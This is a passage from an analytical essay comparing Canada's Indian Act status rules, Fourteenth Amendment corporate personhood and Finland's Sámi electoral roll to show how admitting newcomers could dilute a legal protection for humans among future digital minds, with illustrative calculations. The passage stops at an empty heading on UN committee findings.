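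Indigenous Services Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Senate Committee on Indigenous Peoples (APPA)* (2025), a briefing for a minister's hearing, gives the number of registered people in December 2024 as 1,116,323. They are a small fraction of the population that elects Parliament, which decides who qualifies for registration. Registration brings health benefits, funding for higher education and, in certain situations, tax exemptions. It is separate from membership in a First Nation. About 230 First Nations control their own membership lists under the Act, and about 40 more do so through self-government arrangements.

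Until 1985 the Act took away people's status through "enfranchisement", which gave them the ordinary rights of citizens in exchange. At various times, people lost status automatically for earning a degree, for becoming a doctor, lawyer or clergyman, or for living abroad for more than five years without permission. The degree and profession rules were a capacity threshold in reverse, removing people for achieving too much. Others applied for enfranchisement, some to keep their children out of residential schools, the boarding schools that Indigenous children were forced to attend. Indigenous Services Canada now calls enfranchisement a racist policy of assimilation.

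The Act also removed status through marriage. A woman born into a First Nation lost her status if she married a man without it, while a man with status kept his and passed it to his wife, even if she was born outside any First Nation.

The losses also affect people not yet born. In 1958 all 121 remaining members of the Michel Callihoo band were enfranchised together, and the band ceased to exist. Restoring the group today would entitle about 1,100 people, most of them descendants.

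JFK Law's *Treaty Withdrawal, Métis Scrip And Indian Status* (2026) describes a case now before the Supreme Court of Canada about an even older renunciation. From 1879 the government let Métis people, an Indigenous people of mixed First Nations and European origin, withdraw from a treaty and instead take scrip (a certificate for $240 or 240 acres of land). St. Pierre Cook was about seventeen in 1886 when his grandfather withdrew, allegedly also on Cook's behalf. Two of Cook's descendants, Bertha Isbister and her daughter Sharon Bocchini, later sought Indian status. The authorities refused them in 2006, registered them in 2007 and removed them in 2009 after reviewing the historical record. Both women have since died, but in October 2026 the court agreed to hear an appeal by the estate, which argues that the law of 1886 did not let the head of a household give up a minor's treaty rights.

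### The second-generation cut-off

In 1985 Parliament ended enfranchisement and stopped people from gaining or losing status through marriage. The same reform restored status to many people who had lost it and divided registered people into two main categories, named after sections 6(1) and 6(2) of the Act. Both categories carry status, but they differ in what a person can pass on.

| Parents | Child's position |
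|---|---|
| Two registered parents, in either category | 6(1) |
| One 6(1) parent and one unregistered parent | 6(2) |
| One 6(2) parent and one unregistered parent | No status |

A family line therefore loses status after two successive generations in which the other parent is unregistered, a rule known as the second-generation cut-off. If two people in category 6(2) have a child together, the child is in 6(1) and the count starts again.

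The following calculation shows the rule's effect at an invented rate. It starts with 1,000 people in category 6(1). In every generation, 40 per cent of registered people have their children with unregistered partners, and every couple has two children. Those who lose status have children only with unregistered partners.

| Generation | 6(1) | 6(2) | No status | Eligible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
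| Original members | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Children | 600 | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| Grandchildren | 840 | 480 | 640 | 67% |
| Great-grandchildren | 792 | 672 | 1,664 | 47% |

All the children are eligible, so the rule seems harmless for a generation. By the third generation, more than half of the descendants have no status. In reality, some descendants would have children with registered partners, which would raise the eligible share somewhat.

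The number of eligible people still grows, from 1,000 to 1,464, because two registered people have two children if they have them together, but four in total if each has them with an outsider. Under these assumptions, the eligible population grows in the long run if fewer than half of registered people have children with outsiders, and shrinks if more than half do. If 80 per cent did, the original 1,000 would have 1,800 eligible children but only 680 eligible grandchildren.

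Official projections also show growth. If the rule stays the same, Indigenous Services Canada expects 1,629,635 registered people by 2066, 46 per cent more than in 2024. Under a one-parent rule, where one registered parent is always enough, it expects 1,949,735. The difference of 320,100 people comes from a high-growth scenario.

The same briefing warns that the cut-off could gradually eliminate the registered population. This is compatible with the projection, which ends in 2066 and covers the whole country. The rule has its worst effects in small communities, where more people have children with unregistered partners. Castanet's *Opposition parties back changes to status rules in Indian Act* reports that some chiefs fear their communities will have no federally recognised members in the next generation, which the national projection neither confirms nor refutes.

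The cut-off also divides families. About 25,000 people in category 6(2) have a brother or sister in 6(1), often because one was born before the 1985 change took effect and the other after it. The siblings' children can differ in status even if both siblings have unregistered partners. Grace Blake, a delegate at the Dene National Assembly, says in Bulowski's *Proposed changes to second generation cut-off are in Liberals' hands* (2026) that a child without status can lose health benefits, school funding and a place on the band list, among other things.

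### Bill S-2

Bill S-2 was narrower when the government introduced it in the Senate in May 2025. Enfranchised people had regained status in 1985, but often in a form that their grandchildren could not inherit. A group of affected families challenged this in 2021 in the Nicholas case, and in August 2025 the Supreme Court of British Columbia held that the rules violated the constitutional guarantee of equality. The original bill gave these families the same power to pass on status as others. It also let women who had lost membership in a First Nation through marriage rejoin it, along with their descendants, replaced offensive language, and allowed people to leave the register.

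That last provision avoids the worst feature of enfranchisement, because a person who leaves can return later and her departure does not affect her descendants' entitlement.

Castanet reported that the original bill would have helped about 3,500 people, while CKOM reported some 6,000. The figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. Indigenous Services Canada estimated 3,500 newly entitled people over five years, including the 1,100 connected with the Michel band, and Statistics Canada estimated 6,246 over thirteen years.

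Senators thought Bill S-2, which would amend Canada's Indian Act, was too limited, and they added a one-parent rule against the government's advice. Under this rule, set out in the Senate of Canada's *Bill S-2* (2025), a child with at least one entitled parent would be in category 6(1), and category 6(2) would disappear. The change would take effect twelve months after the bill became law. The Senate passed the amended bill on 4 December 2025 by 63 votes to none, with eight abstentions (Senate of Canada, *Vote Details*, 2025). Global News gives the date as 10 December, but the official record should be preferred.

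The amendment would immediately entitle about 22,620 more people. In the February 2026 House of Commons debate, recorded in openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Indian Act (new registration entitlements)*, the Conservative MP Jamie Schmale cited an estimate of 200,000 to 320,000 over forty years. He said later additions would be 5,000 to 7,500 a year, or about a dozen for each First Nation. Another Conservative, Billy Morin, gave 22,000 in the first year and 7,000 to 8,000 in each later year. These figures roughly match the high official projection but may overstate actual registrations, since Schmale said that fewer than 12 per cent of eligible people registered after some earlier reforms.

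#### The case for consulting first

The government says it wants to end the cut-off but must first consult First Nations about what should replace it. It argues that the constitution requires consultation, and that a solution imposed by Parliament would repeat how earlier governments treated them. In a statement to Global News, the minister's office said the consultation was about "how, not whether" to act.

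First Nations have suggested an alternative in which each nation controls entitlement itself. Some proposals would set thresholds of ancestry or DNA, replacing a rule about parents with a scale, which would be easier to tighten later.

The government also links the cut-off to the vote a First Nation must hold to take control of its membership list. A majority of its electors must vote, and a majority of those voting must approve. Only two First Nations completed this process in the ten years before the 2025 briefing. In a nation with 1,000 electors, 501 must vote. If the one-parent rule adds 400 electors, 701 must vote, and many of the new electors will live elsewhere and may be hard to reach. Ending the cut-off without changing the voting rule could therefore make self-government harder for some nations.

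Supporters of the amendment reply that First Nations have discussed the cut-off with Ottawa for decades, and that the twelve-month delay leaves time to work out the details. All four opposition parties in the House backed the amendment in February 2026. The Assembly of First Nations also supported it and asked for more federal money to help communities absorb new members.

Some critics also question the government's reasons for the delay. Senator Paul Prosper, who proposed the amendment, said the government appeared to be avoiding the extra cost (Passafiume, 2026, *Senator, MP, advocate call on Ottawa to pass Indian Act status law*). The delay keeps people out of the register whatever the reason for it, so we can't tell from their exclusion whether Prosper is right.

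#### Cost and over-inclusion

Schmale put the cost at about $2,000 a year for each new registrant. For all 320,100 people in the high projection, that would be about $640 million a year by 2066. The retired judge Brian Giesbrecht expects at least $1 billion a year for about 300,000 people, or some $3,300 each. His opinion piece, Giesbrecht (2026), *The list of 'status' Indians is growing longer*, opposes the amendment. The estimates differ mostly in the cost per person. Schmale also argues that no cost can justify denying people a constitutional right to equality. That answers the cost objection only if the cut-off violates that right, and the Nicholas decision concerned enfranchisement, not the cut-off.

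Giesbrecht also objects that the amendment would give status to people with little Indigenous ancestry, and he wants inherited status phased out. Schmale replies that the new members would be children and grandchildren of people who have status now. That is true of the first beneficiaries, but the one-parent rule has no generational limit, so a distant descendant could eventually qualify through a single line of ancestors. This admits too many people if the purpose of status is to compensate people according to their share of ancestry. But if status marks belonging to a nation that continues through its families, the share of ancestry matters much less, and the better question is who should decide membership.

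The bill was still in the House in early November 2026. On 22 October, Liberal members of the committee studying it voted against starting a detailed review of its clauses, according to *Carney Government Regresses on Women's Rights* (2026) by the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs, which campaigns for the amendment. Murray (2026) reports in *ISC Minister Pushing to curb Second-Generation Cut-Off Legislation* that the minister promised in July to push for separate legislation on the cut-off by the end of the year. A wider review of the Indian Act, announced in October, may or may not lead to the Act's repeal.

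Meanwhile, the court's remedy has applied since 13 June 2026, but only to people with a sufficient connection to British Columbia, according to Indigenous Services Canada's *Bill S-2, An Act to amend the Indian Act (new registration entitlements)*. Two people with the same family history can therefore receive different decisions on registration because of where they live.

### From legal status to legal humanity

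The Canadian case shows that a rule of descent can narrow a class even while the class grows. Anyone who tracked only the size of the register would miss the losses among the original members' descendants. The reform that introduced the cut-off also restored status to many people. When a law benefits living people but restricts later generations, its supporters may notice only the benefit.

The stakes would be much higher in the digital case. A Canadian who lacks status still has citizenship, a vote and the protection of the criminal law, and the Nicholas families used the courts to challenge their exclusion. Under the model clause, a person whom the law no longer classifies as human would also lose the protection of the ban on killing, so she might not live long enough to win a court case.

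First Nations also have an identity that does not depend on the federal register, and many can recognise members whom the federal government does not. Humans could likewise keep their own list. But the digital majority's courts would apply the legal definition, and a person who was only on the humans' list would have no claim under the clause.

Digital minds would not usually have children with biological humans, so the closest parallel to the cut-off is a law about people with genetic edits. Suppose this law treats unedited people as the Canadian rule treats registered parents, and edited people as it treats unregistered ones. Suppose also that people choose partners without regard to status and every couple has two children. The table shows the members' share of the population in each generation if all the original members belong to the full category, 6(1).

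| Generation | If members start at 60% | If members start at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Original population | 60% | 10% |
| Children | 84% | 19% |
| Grandchildren | 82% | 5% |
| Great-grandchildren | 93% | 7% |
| Next generation | 96% | 1% |

The same rule brings almost everybody into the class when members are common and almost eliminates the class when they are rare. In a large majority, members mostly meet other members, and the occasional children they have with outsiders can regain the full category in the next generation. If members are a small minority, they mostly meet outsiders, so their descendants soon lose entitlement. A legislature could adopt such a rule in good faith while nearly everyone was unedited, and it would do no damage as long as that remained true. If edited people later became the great majority, for instance through immigration, the rule would start to empty the class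 without any change in its wording.

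## Dilution: how admitting newcomers weakens a protection

Humans can keep their protected legal status but lose most of its value if enough newcomers gain it too. Uploads are the most likely newcomers, because many people will think it unjust to exclude someone who remembers being human. What the original members lose, and how soon, depends on what the protective clause gives them.

The calculations below are illustrations, not forecasts. They reuse the invented example of eight billion humans and one million uploads, with the number of uploads doubling every month, and assume that the law admits every upload.

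### A fixed fund

Suppose H original members share a fixed fund equally and the law admits k newcomers. Each original member's share then falls to

H / (H + k)

of what it was.

| Months | Uploads in the class | What remains of each human's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 99.99% |
| 10 | 1.02 billion | 89% |
| 13 | 8.2 billion | 49% |
| 17 | 131 billion | 5.8% |
| 20 | 1.05 trillion | 0.8% |

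The loss stays below 1 per cent for the first six months, so humans who judged the policy by its early effects would see little to object to.

Under the compromise that gives humans 0.01 per cent of all resources and digital minds the rest, the formula gives each of eight billion people one part in 80 trillion. Bostrom and Shulman also tentatively suggest that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. The humans' 0.01 per cent is 100 billion quadrillionths, enough to give that minimum to all eight billion humans and 92 billion newcomers. The number of uploads passes 92 billion during the seventeenth month.

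A much larger slice doesn't last much longer. Bostrom and Shulman's most generous suggestion is that "incumbent humanity" should control a significant fraction of all wealth, such as 10 per cent. That is a thousand times as much, but it would postpone the shortfall by only ten doublings. (A court might read "incumbent" as excluding anyone who arrived later, in which case the uploads would have no claim on the 10 per cent.)

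A smaller share may matter little if the fund is enormous. Bostrom and Shulman think that humans might find 0.01 per cent of everything at least 90 per cent as desirable as having it all. On that view, dividing humanity's resources by ten thousand reduces their value by at most a tenth. Suppose that each further division by ten thousand reduces it by the same amount again. Admitting a trillion uploads, which divides each share by about 126, would then make humans lose at most about another five percentage points. Someone who accepts the original compromise because of the astronomical wealth behind it should therefore not worry much about the first trillion admissions.

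The answer is very different for a fund that pays for food and housing. Suppose each human begins with ten times what she needs to live. Her share falls to bare subsistence once the class has 80 billion members, after about sixteen months. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If all costs followed that ratio, an upload would need only 1/120 of what a human needs. Uploads would still be rich when humans became destitute, and the class could grow to 9.6 trillion before any upload went short. By then uploads would have held most of the class's votes for many months, with no reason of their own to stop admissions.

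Newcomers may also pay into the fund. Under the model clause, humans receive one per cent of public revenue, which grows if uploads work and pay taxes. If eight billion humans and a trillion uploads each contribute the same amount, each human receives about 1.26 times that amount before the uploads join the class, and each member receives one hundredth of it afterwards. Admitting more members who contribute equally would not reduce the payment further, but a fall in the average contribution would. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition could drive wages down towards the cost of running a digital mind, and that population growth would then make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable".

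### A veto

A veto does not shrink gradually. Suppose that changing the clause requires the approval of a fraction q of the class, and that the newcomers vote as a bloc. They can pass a change alone once they make up that fraction, which happens when

k ≥ qH / (1 − q).

At two thirds this is 2H, or 16 billion uploads. At nine tenths it is 9H, or 72 billion.

The newcomers can block other people's changes much earlier, because blocking takes only a share just over 1 − q. They reach that share when k exceeds (1 − q)H / q.

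| Approval needed | Uploads can block changes after | Uploads can pass changes alone after |
|---|---|---|
| Just over half | 13.0 months | 13.0 months |
| Two thirds | 12.0 months | 14.0 months |
| Nine tenths | 9.8 months | 16.1 months |
| Ninety-nine hundredths | 6.3 months | 19.6 months |

Raising the requirement from two thirds to nine tenths multiplies the number of newcomers needed by 4.5, which is little more than two doublings. The higher requirement also gives humans less time to repair the clause themselves. At nine tenths, they would have to pass any limit on admissions within ten months, while there was still only one upload for every nine humans and the danger might seem remote.

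A high threshold protects humans much better if the newcomers disagree with one another. If one upload in twenty votes with the humans, a change that needs nine tenths of the vote can't pass until there are 18H uploads, which takes one more month. If one in ten does, the other uploads can never reach nine tenths, however many there are. With a two-thirds threshold, the humans would need one upload in three on their side to block changes permanently. Uploads who remember being human might well include enough allies to make up a tenth, but mass-produced copies of one hostile mind would not.

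The model clause requires only a simple majority of humans for land laws and for the humans' consent to amendments, so the admitted uploads could control both after thirteen months.

### An immunity

An immunity does not weaken just because more beings hold it. If admitting newcomers weakens the ban on killing, it does so by changing how courts interpret the ban, which could happen in at least three ways.

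Courts might restate the right so that it fits every member of the protected class. Suppose someone deletes an upload who has a recent backup. A court may reasonably decide that this was not a killing, because the upload can resume from the backup. Bostrom and Shulman hold that moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in survival, and that this need not be objectionable if the mind consents. A court that accepted this might define killing as the destruction of a mind's last recoverable copy. If it applied that definition to everyone, somebody could lawfully shoot a woman whose brain scan was in storage, even if she had agreed to the scan only as a precaution and did not believe that the resulting upload would be her.

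Admission also turns some conflicts between members and outsiders into conflicts between members. Suppose during a blackout there is only enough fuel to keep one patient alive for a month or ten uploads running for a year. If only the patient is a member of the protected class, a court can easily order the fuel sent to the hospital. If the uploads are members too, the court has to weigh one member against ten, and Shulman and Bostrom think a ratio like this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds.

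The cost of investigating deaths could also weaken the protection. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic competition could lead owners to erase outdated digital minds very often and replace them with newer ones. If the class included a trillion uploads and one in a thousand were erased each year, the police would have a billion suspected killings to investigate annually. A legislature might respond by replacing full investigations with an automatic check that lasts a second. If the law had to treat all members alike, the death of a biological human would get the same check. This pressure may be weaker than it appears, though, because investigators could be digital too. Bostrom and Shulman describe digital inspectors who examine a private computer, report any crime and then discard the memory of everything else. If society can copy inspectors as cheaply as suspects, it may not need to lower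 the standard of investigation.

### The Fourteenth Amendment as a test

The United States adopted the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868 to secure the rights of people freed from slavery. It forbids states from denying "any person" the equal protection of the laws. Federal courts later accepted that business corporations are also persons under this clause, so we can examine how the people it was meant to protect fared after corporations were admitted.

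Corporations gained this protection without any change to the text. Roscoe Conkling, a former senator who had served on the committee that drafted the amendment, made an early attempt to win it for them in 1882. Representing a railway company, he told the Supreme Court that the committee had replaced "citizens" with "persons" to cover corporations. Winkler (2018), in *We the Corporations*, recounts this claim and shows that it was false. However, Atkinson (2025), in *The Northern Man and His Corporations, the Southern Man and His Slaves*, argues that the amendment's main drafter, John Bingham, did have corporations in mind. If she is right, corporations were less of an unintended addition than the usual account suggests.

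In 1886, the Court ruled for the same company in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, but only because officials had assessed its property incorrectly. Chief Justice Morrison Waite appeared to accept in a remark, without discussion, that the amendment covered corporations, but he later insisted that the remark had little importance. Two years after the ruling, Justice Stephen Field wrote for the Court that corporations were conceded to be persons, and cited *Santa Clara*. Atkinson points out in *Frankenstein's Baby* (2022) that the *Santa Clara* opinion had not held this, and that the Court never explained its position in detail.

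The Court decided *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* on the same day as *Santa Clara*. San Francisco officials had used their discretion to refuse laundry permits only to Chinese owners, and the Court held that this violated equal protection. Yick Wo's lawyer was Hall McAllister, whose law partner had represented the Southern Pacific. Atkinson argues that a small group of corporate lawyers deliberately brought cases for both Chinese immigrants and corporations. If Chinese immigrants could claim a protection meant for Black Americans, shareholders could present themselves as the next persecuted minority.

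#### What the count of cases proves

The best-known evidence of what followed is a count of the Fourteenth Amendment cases that reached the Supreme Court between 1868 and 1912. Of the 604 cases, 312 (about 52 per cent) involved corporations and 28 (about 5 per cent) involved Black Americans. The count comes from *The Fourteenth Amendment and the States* (Collins, 1974), a reprint of a 1912 book. Collins says he examined every case himself and used indexes and digests only to compare results. Atkinson and Winkler both rely on a count of this period that ends in 1912, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Atkinson puts the cases involving Black Americans at about one a year, but 28 cases in 44 years is closer to two every three years.

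Later writers have sometimes drawn more from the count than it supports. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Long March of the Corporate Rights Movement*, corporations brought all 312 cases and won most of them. Atkinson says only that the cases "involved" corporations, which does not tell us who started them. She also reports that the historians Ruth Bloch and Naomi Lamoreaux consider the protection corporations received "very limited", because their claims often failed. It is therefore safe to say that corporations took part in about half of the cases, but not that they won most of them.

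The count also measures litigation, which is a poor guide to protection. A group may rarely go to court because nobody violates its rights, because it cannot afford lawyers, or because it has given up after earlier defeats.

#### Did corporations weaken the protection of Black citizens?

The order of events suggests that they were not the main cause, because the Supreme Court had already narrowed the amendment in two decisions before *Santa Clara*. In *United States v. Cruikshank*, in the 1870s, it held that the amendment restrained states and not private individuals, and therefore threw out convictions that followed a massacre of Black citizens in Louisiana. In the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883, it struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport on the same reasoning. The historian Eric Foner, whom Atkinson quotes, says that *Cruikshank* alone left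 the amendment "all but meaningless" to Black Americans.

*Plessy v. Ferguson*, which upheld racially segregated railway carriages, came later, in 1896. If the arrival of corporations had lowered the general standard, corporations should have suffered too, but the Court was striking down business regulations in the same period, including minimum-wage laws. Women had already lost their early claims under the amendment in the 1870s. Chinese immigrants had won against state and local laws, but got little help against Congress, because the amendment binds only the states. The judges' views of what the amendment covered, and of whose complaints to take seriously, explain this pattern better than the number or kind of people and corporations it protected.

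One version of the reinterpretation argument has some support. In 1888 the Court upheld special rules for railways in the same opinion in which Field called corporations persons. A law that treats all persons equally is workable only if it allows reasonable distinctions, especially when some of the persons are railways. In *Plessy*, the Court asked whether segregation was a reasonable regulation and gave the legislature wide discretion to decide. Corporate cases may have made this lenient test more familiar, but they did not create it, because Field had applied a similar one to laundries in 1885, before *Santa Clara*.

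There is also evidence that heavy caseloads put pressure on courts, although the predicted result did not follow. After Congress restricted Chinese immigration in 1882, so many immigrants challenged their exclusion that Judge Ogden Hoffman of the federal court in California warned that the courts would become unable to do their ordinary work. The courts later deferred more and more to Congress on immigration, though Atkinson doesn't claim that the caseload caused this. In any case, the immigrants bore the loss, and the courts did not lower the standard for everybody.

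Judges can also give members of one class different rights. In 1906 the Supreme Court said that the "liberty" in the Fourteenth Amendment belonged only to natural persons, so corporations could claim protection for their property but not for liberties such as free speech. A court could similarly define killing one way for uploads and another way for biological humans. But such distinctions may not last. Winkler notes that within a few decades, famous liberal judges on the Supreme Court began extending liberty rights to corporations.

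In some ways, the newcomers made the protection stronger. From the 1940s, racial minorities used *Yick Wo* to fight discrimination in schools, housing and voting, and women and gay people later relied on it too. *Black Civil Rights and Black Corporate Rights* (Atkinson, 2025) describes a 1908 case in which a corporation with Black owners bought land for an amusement park in a white suburb of a Virginia city, despite a covenant prohibiting sales to persons of African descent. The state's highest court held that the covenant did not apply because a corporation has no race, so the owners gained more from the corporation's legal personhood than from their own.

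Corporate personhood has also blocked some human claims. An 1866 federal law bans racial discrimination in contracts, but only a party to the contract can sue under it. Atkinson explains that if a Black businesswoman signs contracts through her company, the company is the only "person" that can sue over discrimination against her. She has no remedy unless the court accepts that a company can have a racial identity.

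#### How far the comparison extends to digital minds

Corporations are probably a poor precedent for digital minds. Winkler finds that courts usually gave rights to corporations as associations of people who already had those rights. Blair and Pollman (2015), in *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights*, reach the same conclusion from two centuries of cases. A railway could claim equal protection because its shareholders could. A digital mind built from scratch has no shareholders, so a court would have to recognise the mind's own interests, and the success of corporations does not make that more likely. Laws that protect animals may be a better precedent, since animals also have interests but cannot derive rights from human members.

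Uploads are an exception. An upload can argue that he is the person who was scanned and has kept his old rights instead of acquiring new ones. This argument is stronger than the one corporations used. It weakens if there are a thousand copies, because they all derive their claim from one person, who had only one vote and one share.

The difference between corporations and digital minds also affects how much dilution we should expect. When a corporation wins a case, its human owners benefit. Corporations also cannot vote, so they cannot take over a veto, however many are registered. Digital minds would keep their gains and could vote. The history of the Fourteenth Amendment is therefore somewhat reassuring about immunities, but we can learn almost nothing from it about funds and vetoes.

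### From protecting a class to forbidding a classification

Courts can read a guarantee of equality in two ways, which American lawyers call antisubordination and anticlassification. Under the antisubordination reading, the guarantee protects groups that others have kept down, so it can allow a law that helps such a group. Under the anticlassification reading, it forbids the state to sort people by a trait such as race, whoever benefits. This reading has no protected class in the ordinary sense, because everybody has a race and anybody can sue.

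Atkinson thinks the Chinese and corporate cases of the nineteenth century led the Supreme Court towards the second reading. Field's version of equality required treating a poor labourer and a millionaire the same. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), a white applicant challenged a medical school that reserved places for minority students. Justice Lewis Powell, whose opinion decided the case, cited *Yick Wo* five times in concluding that equal protection must mean the same thing for people of every colour. Atkinson concedes that the Court could have reached modern doctrine by another route. The influence of the corporate cases remains uncertain, because nearly a century separates *Santa Clara* from *Bakke* and the Court in *Yick Wo* could have written everything it said about race with only the laundry owner in mind.

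*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) took this reading much further. An organisation representing rejected applicants claimed that Harvard's use of race in admissions discriminated against Asian Americans, and it brought a similar case against the University of North Carolina. The Supreme Court ruled against both universities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that their aims were too vague for a court to measure, and that their programmes relied on racial stereotypes and had no clear end point. He also reasoned that because places are limited, a university cannot favour some applicants because of their race without disadvantaging others. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life. The majority quoted *Yick Wo* to support the view that equal protection applies to everyone.

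*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) was about the federal statute that bans employment discrimination. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over for promotion in favour of a lesbian, then demoted her and given her job to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim because she lacked the extra evidence they required from majority-group plaintiffs, which had to show that the employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement because the statute protects "any individual". It sent the case back without deciding whether Ames had suffered discrimination.

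These decisions had different effects on the groups that civil rights law was mainly written to help. Harvard has a limited number of places, and if a university had used race to increase the number of Black students, ending that practice left fewer places for them. Ames's victory took no legal right from gay employees, who must prove the same things as before, though they may lose indirectly, for example if employers abandon diversity programmes because they fear more lawsuits. In Ames, the Court also achieved equality by removing a burden from one group. Imposing the burden on everyone would have been just as equal, and a legislature worried about the number of claims might prefer that.

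#### A ban on classifying by humanity

Suppose a court read the clause on humans the same way, as a ban on treating any being differently because it is or is not human. The ban on killing would extend to every digital mind. The humans' revenue share and their veto over land laws would become unlawful because both treat humans differently, so humans would lose them even if the digital majority admitted no newcomers to the class.

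A principle that began as a protection for digital minds could later weaken the protection of humans. Bostrom and Shulman write that the most critical function of substrate non-discrimination is to stop digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste". A ban on classifying minds by substrate serves that purpose while digital minds are few and powerless, but it could remove the special protections of a human minority once digital minds are a huge majority. Their version of the principle does not require this. They say that equal moral status allows different treatment and that a workable political settlement may require limits on the principle, but a court might not keep those qualifications.

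Supporters of the anticlassification reading can point to the words "any person" and "any individual". They can also argue that it is unfair to make an applicant who has done nothing wrong bear the burden of past injustice. Powell added a practical argument in *Bakke*: the white majority includes many groups that have suffered discrimination, and he saw no principled way for judges to decide which groups deserve special help. A court that made this decision would be deciding who belongs to the protected class, and a political majority could try to influence it. If the law protects everyone, there is no class from which to exclude a person in a coma or a person with brain implants. A symmetrical rule also continues to apply when a majority becomes a minority, as humans would in this case.

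Critics reply that identical treatment preserves existing inequality. In her dissent in the Harvard case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that ignoring race entrenches inequality in a society where race still affects people's opportunities. The same objection applies to humans among digital minds. A single market price for electricity does not classify anyone, but if a month of human life takes as much energy as ten years of digital life, digital minds could bid the price above what humans can pay. Guaranteeing humans a share of revenue would protect them from this, but a ban on classification would forbid such a guarantee.

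The better reading for humans depends mostly on the source of the danger. A ban on classification would help against laws that openly singled humans out, as long as the courts enforced the ban. It would not protect humans from high prices, a lack of land or an election in which they cast less than one per cent of the votes.

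## Admission against the group's will: the Sámi electoral roll in Finland

The Sámi are an Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. In Finland they elect their own parliament, and the Supreme Administrative Court has added people to the electoral roll after the Sámi Parliament refused them. This is the closest real case of a majority's institution enlarging a minority's membership against the minority's will. The case is mild because the numbers were small, the newcomers said they were Sámi, and the judges thought they were protecting individuals from discrimination.

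### The Sámi Parliament and its voters

About 10,000 Sámi live in Finland, roughly half of them in their traditional homeland in the far north, according to Mac Dougall in *UN finds Finland violated political rights of indigenous Sámi people*. They make up fewer than one in 500 of the country's population. The constitution gives them autonomy over their language and culture within the homeland, and they exercise it through the 21-member Sámi Parliament in Inari. The Parliament distributes grants. The authorities must negotiate with it over matters such as mining and land use in the homeland, but it cannot veto their decisions.

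Finnish law has the same weakness as the model clause for humans. The constitution contains the protection, but an ordinary statute, the Sámi Parliament Act of 1995, determines who may vote. Under the original section 3, a voter had to consider herself Sámi and also meet one of three objective criteria:

- Language: she, a parent or a grandparent had learned Sámi as a first language.
- Records: she was a descendant of somebody whom a land, tax or population register listed as a mountain, forest or fishing Lapp. ("Lapp" is an old word for the Sámi that many of them find offensive.)
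- Parentage: at least one of her parents was, or could have been, a voter in elections to the Sámi Parliament or to the elected Sámi body that preceded it.

The Sámi Parliament never accepted the second criterion, usually called the Lapp criterion. The Saami Council's *Statement on the Reform of the Sámi Parliament Act* explains that "Lapp" in the tax records described a way of making a living, and that officials applied it to Finns and settlers too. The criterion's wording also set no limit on generations, whereas the language criterion stopped at grandparents. If an official in 1750 had listed a Finnish settler as a fishing Lapp, and the settler and all his descendants had two children each, the ninth generation would number 512. Any of them who considered themselves Sámi could invoke that one entry.

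### The rulings of 2011 and 2015

The Sámi Parliament's election board decides on applications to the electoral roll, but rejected applicants could appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court, whose decision was final. CGLJ's *Human Rights Committee*, a legal summary of the dispute, reports that in September 2011 the court departed from the accepted reading of section 3 and gave priority to whether applicants considered themselves Sámi. This was a step towards the liberal rule of pure self-identification.

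Before the 2015 election, 182 people appealed to the court after the board refused them. The court admitted 93 of them and acknowledged that most of the 93 met none of the three objective criteria. It rejected the other 89, so a claim to be Sámi was still not enough on its own. The Sámi Parliament's *UN Human Rights Committee* (2019) describes the test as the court's own "overall consideration" of each person.

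The court gave these rulings on 30 September, four days before voting ended. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's account of the Act, anyone who presented such a ruling before the count could still vote. The Sámi Parliament tried to hold a new election in 2016, but the court held that this would be illegal.

The 93 newcomers made up about 1.6 per cent of the 5,873 names on the roll at the next election, in 2019. They could not have controlled the Sámi Parliament, but they could have decided a seat. Only 2,853 people voted in 2019, or about 136 for each seat. Seats go to the candidates with the most votes, subject to a minimum number of members from each part of the homeland. If all 93 had voted for one candidate, they would therefore have come close to electing a member on their own. At least one of the 93 later won a seat.

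Admission also made a person's descendants eligible, because the children of anyone on the roll met the parentage criterion, and so in turn did their children. If each of the 93 and each of their children had two children with a partner from outside the roll, there would be 186 eligible children and 372 eligible grandchildren. Other members' families can grow in the same way, so the newcomers' share of the roll need not rise. But a mistaken admission would become almost impossible to correct, because the grandchildren would meet an objective criterion that their grandparent never met.

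### The case for the people left out

The court described its approach as "constitutional rights and human rights friendly" and argued that leaving some of the applicants off the roll would discriminate against them. This argument has some force, because many Sámi families stopped speaking Sámi to their children under pressure from the majority to assimilate. A language test can therefore exclude their descendants today.

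Some people also meet the test but cannot prove it. Experts told the Constitutional Law Committee of Finland's parliament that no reliable register records the mother tongues of earlier generations (Grundlagsutskottet, *Betänkande GrUB 4/2025 rd*, 2025). The main source is an incomplete census that the Finnish section of the Nordic Sámi Council carried out in 1962.

Paavo Riihitammela, who joined the roll through a court ruling, argued in 2024 that "language alone does not define a person's identity" and that abolishing the Lapp criterion would discriminate against thousands of Sámi (The Barents Observer, 2024). But Anne Nuorgam, a Sámi who took the dispute to the United Nations, told Mac Dougall that some of the people the court added had shown no strong connection with Sámi culture before. "We identified them as Finns," she said.

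Both may be right about different people, because the Lapp criterion can admit Finns and the language criterion can exclude Sámi. There is no agreed count of either error, and specialists in Indigenous questions consulted by the Finnish Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee disagreed about who should have the vote. The court's concern about discrimination is a good reason to accept weaker evidence from families whose language nobody recorded. It is a poorer reason to admit people who meet none of the criteria, because a more lenient standard of proof would have helped those families without leaving the definition to judges.

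### The findings of two UN committees

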